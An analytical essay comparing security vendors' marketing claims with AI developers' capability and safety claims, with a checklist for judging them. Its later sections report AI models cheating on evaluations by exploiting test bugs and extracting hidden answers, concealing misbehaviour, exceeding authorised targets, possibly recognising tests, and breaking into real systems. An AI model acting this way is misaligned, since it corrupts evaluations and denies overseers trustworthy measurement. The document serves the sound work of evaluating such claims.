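American states have concentrated on audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An ordinary audit compares a company's records with the rules it is supposed to follow, and an auditor can complete one without running a model. The value of the Illinois audits will therefore depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine.

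Two California bills from 2025 concerned who checks AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have some protection in lawsuits. Each body would choose much of its own method, so a certificate might rest on tests, documents or both. The legal protection would also have given developers a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conflicts of interest, but it would not have entitled auditors to test any particular model.

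The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so a company can choose someone who only reads documents. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its four pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls", which is narrower than testing its models, though the pilots include such tests.

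Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to embed evaluators have led to the deepest access so far, but either company can end the access it gives. No law obliged Anthropic to let METR publish its disagreement, and neither company has to invite back an evaluator whose report it dislikes. Legal powers and voluntary access therefore complement each other, since a regulator can compel access but may never do so, while an embedded evaluator sees more but only for as long as the developer allows it.

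Cotra writes that companies are "not in the business of making structured, standardized claims about risk" that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Neither kind of access can solve this problem. An auditor can confirm that a company did what it said it would, but if the company has said only that a risk is "low", the auditor must first decide what "low" means.

### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement claims a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the company must have at least that much.

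A claim can therefore break the rule even if it later turns out to be true. The FTC can ask the company what evidence it had when it published the advertisement, so a critic doesn't have to show that the product fails. Many of the security claims were hard to challenge because critics did have to show this.

Evolv Technologies sold scanners to schools and stadiums, claiming that they used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and flagged ordinary items such as laptops. In one school, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. According to the FTC, the school then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A scanner that catches more knives by stopping far more harmless students doesn't do what Evolv advertised.

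Evolv settled the case under an order that bars it from making claims about detection, false alarms and several other features without evidence. The order also let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv paid no fine and said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether its technology worked. That is partly fair, because the order restricts what Evolv may say and doesn't measure how many weapons its scanners find.

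Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing, barely better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of texts, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The tool may have been much more accurate on academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well the tool works, and to keep that evidence. It also required the company to tell customers about the settlement.

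The two companies made claims that were specific enough to check. The rule does not cover puffery, vague praise that no sensible buyer would take as fact, so "only true next-generation antivirus" is legally safer than "stops 99% of attacks". A careful lawyer might therefore make a company's advertising less informative. The FTC also has to choose which companies to pursue, and it usually acts long after customers have bought the product. Neither order gives outsiders a right to test the next version.

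California has a separate rule for statements about catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, SB 53 has forbidden large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how they manage it, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Under SB 53, the state has to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is possible if a developer says it ran a test it never ran. By Herley's argument, it is much harder if the developer says only that the risk is "very low".

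## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI fails

Many security vendors' claims were as hard to refute as a "very low" risk rating, but others were precise enough to check. The seven cases compare as follows:

| Case | Could the claim be refuted? | Who ran the tests? | Who chose the measure? | Was a name changed? | What happened later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM | Rarely, because vendors could blame the customer | Mostly sellers, who counted rules | Sellers | Yes, repeatedly | Rule coverage stayed near a fifth |
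| UEBA | Rarely, because few vendors gave rates | Customers, and researchers using mostly simulated data | Customers and researchers | In part | Other products absorbed it |
| Next-generation endpoint protection | "99%" yes, "only true" no | Sellers and laboratories | Sellers and laboratories | In part | Researchers bypassed Cylance; NSS withdrew Falcon's score |
| MITRE's public tests | Yes | MITRE | MITRE set the grades, vendors the percentages | No | Participation fell from 30 vendors to 11 |
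| Security copilots | Yes, for speed and accuracy | Mostly sellers | Mostly sellers | In part | Advertisements dropped the caveats |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, but mostly by Anthropic and its partners | Anthropic and some outsiders | Each tester | No | Outside tests supported the claim about exploits |
| Developers' safety claims | "Isolated" yes, "very low risk" hardly | Mostly developers | Mostly developers | In part | Isolation failed; Anthropic raised its risk rating |

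### Which cases fit which pattern

SIEM and UEBA are the clearest cases of untestable claims. Their sellers promised to find hidden attackers without saying how many or under what conditions, so they could explain away almost any result. Endpoint protection and developers' safety claims fit the pattern in part, since both mix testable statements with untestable ones. The other three cases don't fit it, because vendors' claims about MITRE's tests, Microsoft's about its copilots and Anthropic's about Mythos Preview were mostly specific, even where outsiders lacked the access to check them.

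The lack of an independent test is more widespread. It is clearest for SIEM and UEBA, whose sellers offered hardly any outside evidence of how many attackers the products caught. Copilots come close, because Microsoft ran its own trials and Dropzone helped produce the best-known study of its agent. Endpoint protection, Mythos Preview and the safety claims fit only partly, since outsiders tested some of what the makers claimed. MITRE's evaluations are the exception. MITRE (2020) said that vendors had paid for that year's round, which is a reason for suspicion, but the vendors did not choose the attacks and could not hide the results.

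SIEM is the only clear case of relabelling. Sellers have renamed it several times while customers struggled with the same missing logs and broken rules. UEBA partly survives as "insider risk management". "Next-generation" and "agent" each described a real technical change in some products and very little in others. Safetywashing is related because it presents an increase in general ability as a safety improvement. Neither MITRE's tests nor Mythos Preview depended on a new name.

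The AI developers' cases therefore resemble the security cases mainly in who controlled the testing. Giving outside testers access would address much of that problem, but it would not make a vague claim more precise.

### Incentives that require no dishonesty

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a good security product is worth $100,000 to a customer and costs $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A customer who can't tell them apart, and thinks half are good, will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Sellers of good products would lose money at that price, so they leave. Customers then expect only bad products and pay no more than $20,000. Akerlof called this a market for "lemons", American slang for bad cars.

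Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) applied the idea to security products after more than 100 interviews, about half of them with chief information security officers (CISOs). Nine in ten interviewees thought the technology had an efficacy problem, yet none of them referred to a common definition of efficacy. One technology chief estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job and that only 1% test it thoroughly, and other interviewees broadly agreed. A CISO at a telecommunications company said one reason was that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than half of the CISOs relied on their peers' opinions, but if the estimate is right, most of those peers had not tested the product either.

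A seller gains little from such buyers by spending more to make a product effective, but spending more on publicity at least gets the seller noticed. Debate Security cites a count in which six large security companies spent 41% of revenue on sales and marketing, compared with 17% at Microsoft.

The interviews are good evidence about how companies buy, but weaker evidence for Akerlof's explanation. The interviewer suggested that explanation himself after the open questions, and people who have been disappointed by a product may readily accept a theory that blames the market. The company Garrison Technology also paid for his time. eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* quotes a former managing director of JP Morgan Chase who objected to the word "lemons". He thought that vendors were trying to build good products, but that marketing them required dramatic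 claims, which no single tool could fulfil because customers' systems were too complex.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects a more basic assumption, that sellers know how good their security products are. In his example, the maker of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps but can't easily check that it reduces burglaries. A burglar hired to test it may be incompetent or untypical, and a real one looks for whatever the test left out. Grigg argues that because neither sellers nor buyers know what works, buyers tend to copy each other and settle on a set of accepted "best practices".

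The disagreement matters because the two accounts call for different remedies. Buyers or regulators can demand that sellers disclose the quality of their products if the sellers know it, but if they don't, someone has to do the research first. The cases include examples of both. The three vendors that missed AV-Comparatives' required score know they failed, but their customers don't. However, a UEBA vendor knows no better than its customer which attacks went unnoticed in the customer's logs, and Anthropic did not know that its test environments were connected to the internet.

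Owning a car for a year teaches the buyer a lot about it. Owning a security product for a year may teach the buyer very little, for the reason Herley gave: the absence of a breach doesn't show that a system is secure. A small calculation shows how little a quiet year is worth. Suppose that a company has a 10% chance of a breach each year, that a good product would halve the risk to 5%, and that a useless one would leave it unchanged. The company starts out thinking that the product is equally likely to be good or useless:

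| What happens | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|
| Before any experience | 50% |
| One year without a breach | 51% |
| Five years without a breach | 57% |
| A breach in the first year | 33% |

Even after five years without a breach, the company knows hardly more about the product than when it signed the contract. A breach is more informative, but even a good product would allow one in 5% of years, so the vendor can fairly say that a single breach proves nothing.

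Companies' own judgements seem to be as uninformative as this suggests. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses a survey that Microsoft and RSA commissioned from Forrester. Nearly all the companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

A new category makes comparison even harder because there are no earlier tests or experienced customers. An aerospace and defence CISO told Debate Security that new categories often had the greatest problems, with many claims that the company's own laboratory could not substantiate. Another interviewee said that a new vendor gets no attention unless it is the "hot new thing". A new category name can therefore help even an honest seller who has a better product but no easy way to prove it. If the product then disappoints, the seller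 can start again in the next category.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the buyer of a security product, a programmer who asks an AI model for code can often see within minutes whether the code works. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates AI systems as a market for lemons because users often can't tell whether a system is reliable before they commit to it. But even in the simulation, participants who receive no information about individual systems learn something about quality over repeated trials. Akerlof's account of such markets therefore fits everyday AI abilities less well than it fits security products. It fits safety claims better, because if a catastrophe was unlikely anyway, a year in which a model causes none is even weaker evidence of safety than a year without a breach.

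AI developers also publish findings that make their products look bad. Anthropic raised its own risk rating and reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and OpenAI shelved a planned release after the model did badly in safety tests. Among the security cases, Microsoft came closest to this when it published research on how often analysts accepted its phishing agent's mistakes. Cylance, by contrast, patched a flaw in its classifier that outsiders had discovered.

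The shelved release probably cost OpenAI revenue. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview is harder to interpret, because it also advertised how capable the model was.

Wrongly dismissing such a warning as sales talk can do more harm than wrongly dismissing an advertisement. A company that wrongly doubts an endpoint product goes without something useful, but it can buy the product later. People who wrongly doubt a warning about a model may fail to repair their software before attackers get a similar model. Routinely halving every vendor's claims is cautious for a buyer but can be reckless for someone deciding whether to prepare for an attack.

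### Tests that outsiders can repeat

CrowdStrike's licence restricted tests of Falcon, but anyone with the questions and access to a released model can run many general AI benchmarks. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The paper *Schema* (2026) used all 25 public games to evaluate a system that tries to learn such rules. The foundation has another 55 games for tests it runs itself and 55 more for competitions.

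Keeping some games private makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, as some vendors reportedly tuned their products to MITRE's. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proposes hiding tests from sellers for this reason, since a buyer can check only a finite sample of a product's behaviour. Preparing for a known game can greatly raise a model's score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had written for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

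Public methods also let a developer dispute a score with evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI thought the official ARC Prize score for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, 7.8%, was far too low. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable as long as testers reported both the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both kinds of harness, whereas the dispute over Falcon's score had taken 27 months to resolve.

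The two percentages may not be directly comparable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling in its title, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the figures may come from different sets of games. Because 25 games and the scoring rule are public, an outsider can at least try to check whether they do.

This advantage doesn't apply to the claims that worry people most, which are about unreleased models or what a released model could do without its safeguards.

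### Progress that outran expectations

Products in the security cases often changed less than their names. With AI models, the measured change has been large and fast. These were successive best scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, with ARC Prize's standard harness:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at launch | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Between launch and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Between launch and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
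| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The launch score is the figure The Decoder first reported. The next three scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the Opus 5 score from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

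Part of the steepness comes from the scoring rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that a model's score on each level it completes depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person:

level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

A model scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the person, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. It can therefore raise its score a great deal just by wasting fewer actions. The human standard also seems to have become easier to match. At launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, while in September ARC Prize described it as the median player who completed the level. If the median player needs three times as many actions as the second-best, the change would multiply a model's score by nine at most. That would raise the launch score of 0.37% to about 3%, still far below 62.7%.

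A more serious doubt is whether the models became better at unfamiliar puzzles or mainly at this kind. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It quickly recognised common game mechanics but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder notes that this pattern fits training on similar games but doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the actual tasks. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence.

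Still, a sceptic who treated the March scores as a lasting limit would have been wrong within months. The test's designers were surprised too, because they had expected even models that could finish the games to need many more actions than people.

Forecasters outside the AI companies have made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. In an earlier study, it found that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate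 predictions) also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

The new result is less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. According to a comment on the post, the set had 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecasting question was also about the best score of any model, so every new model is another chance for a lucky result. Luck may therefore explain part of the miss, but it poorly explains why the errors were in the same direction on four benchmarks.

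The heads of AI companies may still be wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts may be underestimating progress on benchmarks while the leaders overestimate AI's effects on the world, because solving a hard programming puzzle is only a small part of most jobs. The results are evidence against assuming that every large claim about AI is inflated, but they don't establish any particular one.

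The security industry has a milder example of the same mistake. Cylance's machine learning was not "future-proof", but the method did become standard in endpoint products, and a buyer who dismissed it because of that slogan would have missed a useful technology.

### Why disputed cases can't give a failure rate

These seven cases are known because people argued about them, so we can't use them to estimate how often claims about security products or AI are false. For example, two markets could each have 1,000 claims, with 50 false in the first and 600 false in the second. If critics in each market disputed ten claims and eight turned out to be false, the disputes would look the same in both. Someone who studied only the disputes might conclude that 80% of all claims are false, when the actual rates are 5% and 60%.

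The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some of the worst claims may never have caused a public dispute because nobody could check them, and a dispute usually requires some evidence to argue about. Endpoint protection produced lawsuits and rival videos partly because anyone with a set of files could test it. UEBA attracted much less controversy, although far less evidence supported it.

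The same selection limits what we can infer from the three patterns. Finding relabelling in several disputed cases doesn't show that relabelled products are worse than others, since many good products may also have been relabelled. The seven cases also provide less independent evidence than seven unrelated ones would, because CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Gartner and SE Labs each appear in several of them.

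A researcher could estimate the failure rate by taking a random sample of, say, 200 product announcements from one year, before knowing how any of them turned out. For each claim, the researcher would record what would refute it and whether an independent test existed, then check the outcome three years later. Claims too vague to resolve would need a separate category, because counting them as true would favor the sellers and counting them as false would assume the failures the study was meant to measure.

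## Questions to ask of a new claim

Nobody knows how often such claims are false, so a reader can't discount a new one by a standard amount and has to examine the claim itself. Seven questions help with this, starting with the claim's wording, because a reader can't use evidence without knowing which statement it supports.

Three AI claims from 2026 illustrate these questions: GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

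### 1. What exactly is claimed?

Announcements often combine a precise claim with a much bigger one, and readers tend to remember the bigger one. A good answer to the question "What exactly is being claimed?" names the system, the task, the conditions and the result in one sentence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on September 3, 2026, describes the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and says that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". OpenAI didn't define "most intelligent", and Astra came fourth of six models on the one broad intelligence index in OpenAI's own results table. "Saturates" is more precise, because it means the score is so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show whether another model is better.

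Astra had two scores that day, because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed |
| What the score measures | How models compare under the same minimal conditions | How well a model does with its developer's own memory features |
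| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

OpenAI's claim is therefore true if it reads "with OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private games". If the claim doesn't mention the memory features, readers will think it describes the model alone.

Anthropic's "leads" also has a narrower meaning than it seems. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. No research area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, replaced "leads" with "driven by", which could suggest that Claude also decides what to research.

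A METR time horizon of 11 hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. Readers can mistake it for the length of time the model can work.

### 2. What result would refute it?

Before a test, the claimant should name a date and a result that would count against the claim. If they can't name such a result, no test will settle the claim, and the remaining questions can wait.

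ARC Prize did part of this. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had therefore stated its position before Astra's score came in and before it refused, in September, to call Astra an AGI. Its reason was that games with fixed rules and clear goals leave most human skills untested. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls short of that.

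By this reasoning, a low score counts against AGI but a high score can't establish it. The reasoning is logically sound, but it leaves open what would establish AGI. ARC Prize is still working out what its next tests should measure, so anyone who claims Astra is an AGI has to propose their own test.

Sol had cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, but said it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The argument is consistent, though it looks unfalsifiable at first, because if visible misbehaviour is reassuring, its absence has to be at least somewhat worrying. But it makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI later tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so in 48%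 of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0%. Astra may behave better, but it may also be better at recognising tests, and OpenAI found its written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need a test that Astra can't distinguish from ordinary work.

### 3. What is the denominator?

A percentage can change greatly depending on what it is a share of. CrowdStrike's product, for example, scored 100%, 87% or 37% in the same MITRE test. A good answer gives both the count and the total used to calculate the percentage.

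Astra's 62.7% depends on both the levels it finished and the number of actions it took, so it isn't the share of games it solved. If all levels counted equally, a model that finished every level but needed 26% more actions than people would score about 63%. A model that matched people on 63% of the levels and never finished the others would get the same score, though most users would much prefer the first model.

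OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of cases behind the 0% for going beyond the target. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 3% if there were 100 cases, or about 0.3% if there were 1,000.

To interpret Anthropic's 26% figure, a reader needs to know how the company weights different pieces of work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person one hour, while the other 74 would each take ten. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only 26 of the 766 hours of work, or about 3%. Ghaffary also reported that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. According to Raj, that figure covers everything at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, so it already includes the 26%.

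Small percentages need the same check. Anthropic's monitor blocked only 0.002% of its AI agents' decisions in August, but that was more than 20,000 decisions.

### 4. Who chose the tasks and settings?

People with a stake in the result can choose favourable conditions without cheating, and often without noticing. Ideally, somebody with no stake chooses the conditions. Failing that, the claimant should publish the results for all the conditions it tried.

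For Astra, ARC Prize chose the games and ran both harnesses. OpenAI designed the memory features and decided which score to advertise. It also reported each GPT model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize published all 12 combinations, so we can see how much each choice contributed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
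|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Picking the best effort level hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where the lowest of the six scores is 96.7%. Picking the harness adds 37 points to the best score. In the standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, so it would be unwise to rely on small differences in that column.

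OpenAI said its own harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is a reasonable defence. A customer who uses a product with those memory features should care more about the second column, while someone comparing Astra with another company's model should use the first.

Anthropic had more control over its figure. Epoch AI designed the scale, but Anthropic applied it to its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company used its own models to make the ratings. These ratings could be too high or too low. Outside raters could check by rating a random sample of tasks from February and August without knowing each task's month or Claude's rating.

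Human raters inside the company would not necessarily do better. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In a May review of that argument, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

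### 5. What were the errors, and what would they cost?

A single score counts all errors equally, although one may waste a minute and another may destroy a database. A good evaluation reports each kind of error separately, along with its consequences in actual use. For a detector, this includes false alarms, which lower its precision.

ARC-AGI-3 deducts a few points for an unnecessary move, but an unnecessary action on a company's servers may be impossible to undo. A score of 99.9% on the games therefore doesn't mean that Astra will make one mistake in a thousand at work.

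METR's test of Sol shows how much can depend on the treatment of one kind of error. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness, and its score depended on what METR did with those attempts:

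| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress, enough to support a headline that AI progress has stalled or that it has sped up sharply.

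One advantage of the standard rule is that METR adopted it before testing Sol. It also suits a buyer, who has no use for a program that passes its tests because the model found the answers. But it may understate what the model can do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so we can learn almost nothing from the estimate of 71 hours.

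METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's most important conclusion therefore depends partly on the developer's own results.

### 6. Compared with what simpler method?

An impressive result can add little to what a cheaper tool, an older model or a person would have achieved. A good comparison gives the alternative the same tasks, settings and budget.

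OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those two scores came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the comparison with Sol and admitted that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated it. OpenAI had earlier published a score for Sol with similar memory features, so a fairer comparison is possible:

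| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra leads Sol by 55 points in one column and about 62 in the other, even if Sol's two scores cover different sets of games. TNW's headline is therefore as misleading as the comparison it criticised, because the features alone did not bring Sol close to 99.9%.

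OpenAI was more open about a similar problem with ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. On a new version with 20 recent flaws, Astra scored 39%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. OpenAI explained in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns had lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about three and a half times that.

The comparison with people on ARC-AGI-3 is better than most. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, people were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, if the total covers 55 games.

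The useful comparison for Anthropic's figure is with how fast the research would go without Claude, which can't be worked out from a share of the work. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. In November, METR estimated the pace of progress more directly. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

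### 7. Who can repeat it?

Can anyone besides the claimant run the test? If not, readers have to trust both the claimant's honesty and its competence. A good answer identifies someone with no stake in the result who has repeated the test, or at least could.

ARC Prize's testing software is open, and 25 of the games are public. If those games cost about as much to run as the private ones, an outsider with access to Astra could check a handful of them for a couple of thousand dollars. Explaining the higher score would be harder than repeating it, because OpenAI hides the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, even from ARC Prize.

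Few others could repeat METR's evaluation of Sol, because OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was only for confidentiality, and that METR had not changed any conclusions as a result. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

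Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could calculate the same measure from their own data and have third parties validate it. That would help, but two companies' percentages would be comparable only if they divided their work into tasks in the same way. Anthropic also plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor the figure. METR's November assessment, which relied on such access, gave the public an outside estimate of the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

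### How far a claim should move a reader

The answers will often be incomplete, so a reader needs some way to decide how much a claim or a test result is worth. What matters is how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Let *p* be the reader's belief beforehand, *t* the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *f* the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

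belief afterwards = (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The probability that an announced claim is true follows the formula for a detector's precision, with the prior belief in the claim in place of the base rate. An announcement is weak evidence because it is almost as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a new product works as described. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

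| What the reader learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller makes the claim | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| The seller, asked directly, won't make it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| The product passes an outside test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 66% |
| The product fails that test | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5% |
| A habitual sceptic objects | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
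| The habitual sceptic does not object | 0.10 | 0.05 | 46% |

The seller's claim is very weak evidence that a product works, because most sellers would say the same about one that didn't. A bad product would usually fail the outside test, so passing it is strong evidence.

A reader learns little from a sceptic's objection or a seller's claim when that person would have said the same thing whatever the evidence. Someone who would dismiss Astra's 62.7% because people can solve every game, and its 99.9% because the harness helped, would have objected to any score. A reader learns more when such people reach a conclusion that goes against their usual view. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. If so, the team's estimate of a doubling is more convincing than the same estimate from people who had predicted it.

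The 66% figure holds only if the reader would hear about the test whatever the result. If the seller instead commissioned three independent tests of this kind and published only a pass, a good product would almost certainly have a pass to show, but a bad one would too, 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A published pass would then raise the reader's confidence that the product is good from 30% to only about 47%. This is why it matters that ARC Prize published all 12 of Astra's scores.

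The starting figure of 30% is a judgement, and the disputed cases don't provide a better one. After the same outside test, a reader who starts at 10% would end at 33% and one who starts at 60% would end at 87%, so they can reasonably still disagree. A second test with the same probabilities would bring them to about 69% and 97%, but only if it is independent of the first. A hundred news stories that repeat Astra's 99.9% all report the same run, so readers learn nothing new after the first story.
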